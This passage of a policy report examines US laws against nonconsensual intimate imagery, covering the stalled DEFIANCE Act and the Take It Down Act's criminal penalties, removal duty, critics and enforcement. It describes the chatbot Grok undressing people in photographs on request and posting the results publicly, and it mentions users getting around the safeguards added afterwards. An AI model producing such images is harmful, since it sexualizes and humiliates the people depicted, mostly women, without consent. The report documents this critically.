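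Aikey notes that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke favorably of the bill that month but did not schedule a vote. In July, Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed another outlet's report that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential run in 2028. DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026) reports that she later said it was frozen because her name was on it. This may be true, but the report about Republican leaders relied on unnamed sources, and Ocasio-Cortez has an interest in the explanation.

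Open opposition does not explain the delay. By September the House bill had 64 cosponsors, 32 from each party, according to the Sexual Violence Prevention Association's *Survivors urge the House to Pass the DEFIANCE Act at Advocacy Day* (2026). Semblen lists no member of either chamber as opposed, but it has found no public statement from most members.

Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a House vote (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026)). As of December 2, the Senate's bill was still at the House desk, where it can wait for a floor vote without going to a committee. If the House does not pass it before the session ends in early January, it will expire for a second time and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

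## Criminal penalties and platform removal under the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act is law, while the DEFIANCE Act is still waiting in the House. The Take It Down Act makes publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery a federal crime and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed the bill 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The criminal penalties took effect that day, and platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process.

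### The crime

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has separate offenses for authentic images and digital forgeries. Like the DEFIANCE Act, it leaves out visibly crude fakes. To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that he knowingly published it online and that:

- the person depicted did not consent to its publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
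- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- he intended to cause harm, or the publication did harm her, whether psychologically, financially or in her reputation.

For an authentic image, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the picture was taken or obtained. They do not have to prove lack of consent as such.

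The offenses involving minors do not depend on consent, public concern or actual harm, but the publisher must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify somebody's sexual desire. The law is stricter about images of adults in this respect. A student who posts a fake nude of a classmate can deny that he meant to humiliate her. A jury may well not believe him, but proof that he harmed her is not enough by itself to convict him. Images that count as child pornography fall under older laws.

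The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if the forgery depicts a minor. Courts must also order restitution to the victim.

Making a deepfake and keeping it private is not a crime under the Act. Sharing one privately may not be either, because the Act does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that a court could decide a message to one person is not publication, although at least one federal court has interpreted publication more broadly in a case about Twitter's direct messages.

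### The removal duty

The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host content from users, and to any site that regularly publishes NCII as part of its business. There is no minimum size. Email services, broadband providers and sites that mostly carry content they select themselves are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the duty, sent reminders to 15 companies in May 2026. They included Meta, TikTok and X, as well as the dating company Bumble and the photo host SmugMug (FTC, 2026).

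The person depicted, or someone she authorizes, must submit a written request with a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and contact details. Not knowing who posted the image is the main obstacle to a lawsuit, but it does not prevent a removal request. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

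A platform that does not reasonably comply risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The Act gives victims no right to sue the platform. If the platform ignores a victim, she can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to act.

The removal duty may not cover deepfakes. The criminal section distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", but the removal section mentions only the former. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out. The better reading is probably that the duty covers them, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

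### The coalition letter and its legal claims

In a joint letter on March 25, 2025, ASP and 12 other organizations urged the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee to pass the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), another signatory, published the letter. Because the letter was joint, its arguments are not necessarily Jankowicz's own.

The signatories' main practical argument was that removal can stop an image from spreading only for a short period after it first appears. After that, a victim may have to chase it across dozens or hundreds of sites. They cited no study of how long this period lasts. There is better evidence that platforms respond to legal pressure. *The real problem with the Take It Down Act*, an article in Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, describes an audit led by Qiwei Li of the University of Michigan. Li's team reported AI-generated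 nudes to X, some as nonconsensual images and others as copyright violations. X deleted all of the images reported as copyright violations and none of those reported as nonconsensual.

The letter also argued that state laws leave gaps because abuse often crosses state lines. When The 19th (2025) surveyed state laws that April, 49 states banned sharing authentic intimate images without consent, but only about half of those had laws on synthetic ones. Susanna Gibson, who founded the nonprofit My Own Image, told The 19th that she had met many women whose cases failed because of exceptions in state law, including requirements about intent. Gibson still concentrates on the states because cases there can move faster, and she doubted federal prosecutors would have time for these crimes.

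The letter's legal claims are less reliable. It told the committee that the bill "requires that publishers have intent to cause harm", but for deepfakes of adults, actual harm is enough. The signatories cited this supposed requirement to show that the bill was narrow. The broader text suits Jankowicz's argument better, because a man who says he posted a deepfake as a joke is still guilty if it harmed the woman depicted and the other conditions are met. The letter also said that the removal duty would apply to "large" platforms, a limit that is not in the text.

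The signatories overstated the case law when they wrote that courts had "long recognized" NCII as unprotected speech. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against sharing such images, but the Congressional Research Service reports that most of them applied strict scrutiny, the demanding test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. A law can pass that test even if the speech it restricts is protected. None of those state laws had a removal duty comparable to the Act's, so the rulings are of little help in judging whether that duty is constitutional.

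Finally, the letter said that Congress had modeled the process on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which has survived in court for more than 25 years. The basic procedure is similar, but the new law omits two protections for the person who posted the material:

| | Copyright takedown | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for removal | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Poster's right to object | Counter-notice, after which the host generally restores the material unless the claimant sues | None |
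| Knowingly false claims | Claimant can owe damages | No specific penalty |
| If the platform refuses | It loses a defense against copyright claims | It risks FTC penalties |

The DMCA's record in court is therefore weak support for a stricter duty with fewer safeguards.

### Wrongful removal, selective enforcement and false hope

These omissions are central to the critics' case. A platform risks a large penalty if it wrongly rejects a request, but is generally immune if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) concludes that platforms have a strong incentive to delete whatever people report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that 48 hours is rarely enough to check whether an image is illegal, and that small companies will simply take it down.

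The removal duty also lacks the criminal section's exception for matters of public concern. Platforms could end up removing commercial pornography and news photographs that include nudity. The 19th reports that in early 2025, before the duty existed, the social network Bluesky removed deepfakes of Trump and Elon Musk, then restored them on the grounds that they were part of a newsworthy event. Under the Act, a platform that restored an image after a valid request would take a legal risk.

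Supporters reply that the removal duty covers only NCII and that the person depicted must state her good-faith belief in writing. This offers some protection, but a dishonest person can also sign a statement. The Regulatory Review considers a better reply, that Congress may have deliberately left out a counter-notice to spare victims further harm. Under the copyright model, a woman might have to sue within days to keep an image offline. But this does not explain why the Act has no penalty for knowingly false requests, since such a penalty would burden honest victims very little. Representative Frank Pallone proposed an amendment against false reports, but it failed.

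In a joint letter, civil liberties groups including the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT (2025)) warned that encrypted messaging providers could have to remove material they cannot see, which would push them toward monitoring private messages. The Act requires only reasonable compliance, which may protect these providers, but its explicit exemption for email does not cover encrypted messengers.

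Critics also feared that the FTC would enforce the law selectively, pressuring platforms Trump disliked and sparing those run by his allies. Trump had told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", and had removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Indicator thought the agency was unlikely to pursue X. House Republicans dismissed doubts about the FTC's ability to enforce the law, according to The 19th.

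The Act's critics include Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, who drafted a model federal statute against NCII in 2013. *A “Victory for Survivors” or “Bittersweet News”* (Williams, 2025) reports that Franks welcomed the criminal section, which uses much of her model's language, but called the removal provision a "poison pill" that would probably hurt victims more than it helped them. Victims could be disappointed, since they depend on an agency that may not act. But it is harder to argue that they will be worse off overall, given how little X did without a legal duty.

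When Williams asked about the criticism, Jankowicz answered by email that, when "weighing up" her support for the bill, she had thought of how nauseous she felt on the morning she found the deepfakes of herself. She wrote that young women had no recourse: "They couldn't wait another moment, and neither could I." In the email, she clearly endorsed the Take It Down Act and explained her urgency, but she did not address false requests, censorship or the FTC. She has made no known public statement about how the Trump administration would enforce the law or has enforced it.

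### The Grok images

The first major test came in December 2025, before the removal duty was in force, when Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, began fulfilling users' requests to undress people in photographs. It often posted the result in a public reply to the person depicted. *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) cites an estimate of 6,700 such requests an hour at the peak. The French nonprofit AI Forensics found that 53% of the images Grok generated showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, according to the news site TechYes (2026).

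Musk, who owns X, called demands for limits an attempt to suppress free speech. The company first restricted image generation to paying users, then added technical safeguards about two weeks into the controversy, though some users could still get around them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. In the United States, the only law enforcement action by late January was an investigation by California's attorney general.

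Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the Take It Down Act, called many of the posts "a clear violation" of it, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Some probably were, since publishing a realistic fake nude was already a crime. But the Act's definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual conduct, which would exclude many of the bikini pictures. Prosecutors would also struggle to show that X, rather than the user who requested it, had "knowingly" published a particular image.

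DiResta and Szóka argue that the Act could not have solved the problem even if the removal duty had been in force, because Congress wrote it for sites that host images, not for AI systems that make them. The Act would have required X to delete each image a victim reported, along with identical copies, but not to stop Grok from making another from the same photograph.

### Enforcement since 2025

The Justice Department won its first conviction under the Act in April 2026, when James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty (CyberScoop (2026)). One conviction in nearly a year is a small number for such a common form of abuse, although federal cases often take longer than that. By June the department had also seized websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot (2026)). A seizure takes a whole site offline without each woman having to report each image,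 but the operators may be able to reopen at a new address.

The FTC opened a complaint site when the removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026. The same month it wrote to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, warning them that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no removal process (FTC (2026)). The FTC told the recipients that the letters were not a formal finding of a violation. The duty fits these companies awkwardly, because a nudify app can set up a working request form and still go on producing fake nudes, most of which the women depicted will never know about.

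In September the FTC published instructions for victims whose removal requests had gone unanswered for 48 hours (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)). As of early December, the FTC had filed no known lawsuit under the Act. The lack of lawsuits is consistent with the fear that the agency would spare X, but ordinary delay would explain it equally well, and the agency has apparently not sued the president's opponents under the Act either.

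There is no known constitutional challenge to the Act. If the FTC sued a platform, the platform could raise one in its defense and could also argue that Section 230 still protects it. If a court struck down the removal duty, the criminal penalties would remain in force because the Act makes its provisions severable.

### Sharing after the law passed

The study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, the most detailed evidence on how users reacted, found no visible deterrent effect. They estimated normal activity in each deepfake section using a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other pornography sections that closely matched its activity before the House vote. They then repeated the calculation for the other sections, as if the law had targeted them, to see how unusual the deepfake results were.

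| Site and section | Average weekly difference from the estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more posts | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | 111 more new contributors | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 more posts | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 11 more new contributors | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 more posts | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer posts | 0.167 |
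| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts | 0.100 |

The p-value is the share of sections, including the deepfake section, with a result at least as extreme as that section's. 4chan had only ten sections, so the lowest possible value was 0.100. The site had also been offline for 11 days just before the House vote. Website A's figures are the most convincing because its rules define the section clearly, but the increase there began early, in March.

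The researchers conclude that the law and the closure moved activity between sites without reducing it. The increases are real, but their cause is uncertain. Image generators improved quickly in 2025, and sections for ordinary pornography cannot show how much AI content would have grown anyway. The "AI-generated" section may also include pictures of people who do not exist.

The study's data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so it tests whether news of a criminal ban frightened users, not whether the removal duty works. A later study could use its finding that the sites were not taking deepfakes down as a baseline.

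The 4chan data also support Jankowicz's claim that most targets are private citizens, and do so better than the counts from celebrity sites, though they cover only one forum. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the requests board, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, and most targets seemed to be private individuals.

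### What removal misses

Removal can begin only once a victim knows an image exists and can say where it is. Indicator points out that fake nudes are as likely to spread by direct message, in disappearing posts or offline as to appear where a victim could report them. Even after a platform removes an image, an altered copy no longer counts as "identical", and somebody can make a new fake in seconds.

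The American Sunlight Project published and joined a statement, *Two Dozen Organizations and Individuals Endorse Bipartisan Congressional Letter*, backing a letter to technology companies from Representatives Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, and August Pfluger, a Republican. The signatories ask companies to "prevent deepfake abuse before it occurs" through safeguards, accountability and transparency. They do not specify the safeguards, so it would be hard to tell whether a company had met the request.

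In 2025, ASP and Indicator found thousands of Facebook ads for nudify apps. European Union law requires such ads to name who benefits from them and who paid for them, but ASP's Shultz writes that the advertisers entered fictitious or unverifiable names. Ads aimed at Singapore and Taiwan carried genuine details, which mostly pointed to Southeast Asia. Shultz concludes that either Meta, which owns Facebook, knowingly allowed the false entries or the rules in Singapore and Taiwan are easier to enforce.

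Shultz calls the Take It Down Act a real step but a reactive one. In proposals addressed to the European Union, he argues that platforms should accept ads only from verified businesses, and that app stores, web hosts and advertising networks should stop distributing and profiting from tools made mainly for abuse. Neither ASP nor Jankowicz has issued these recommendations as their own.

His approach has an advantage over removal because one decision by an app store can affect every future victim of an app. Companies can also act voluntarily without raising a First Amendment problem. MrDeepfakes closed after a service provider withdrew, which individual requests had not achieved. But its users had other sites, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research in which websites cut off from advertisers or payment companies found replacements. Nudify apps may be more vulnerable than forums because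 they need a steady supply of new paying customers, but people can also run image models on their own computers.

App stores would also have to decide which tools exist mainly for abuse, which is hard when an app has innocent uses to advertise. Indicator notes that the face-swap service Deepswap had an app on Google Play for years while MrDeepfakes linked to Deepswap from its home page. Legislators face the same difficulty, and their laws must also be constitutional. Minnesota banned nudification technology in 2026, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued that July to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but thinks xAI is right about the law because Minnesota drafted it far too broadly.
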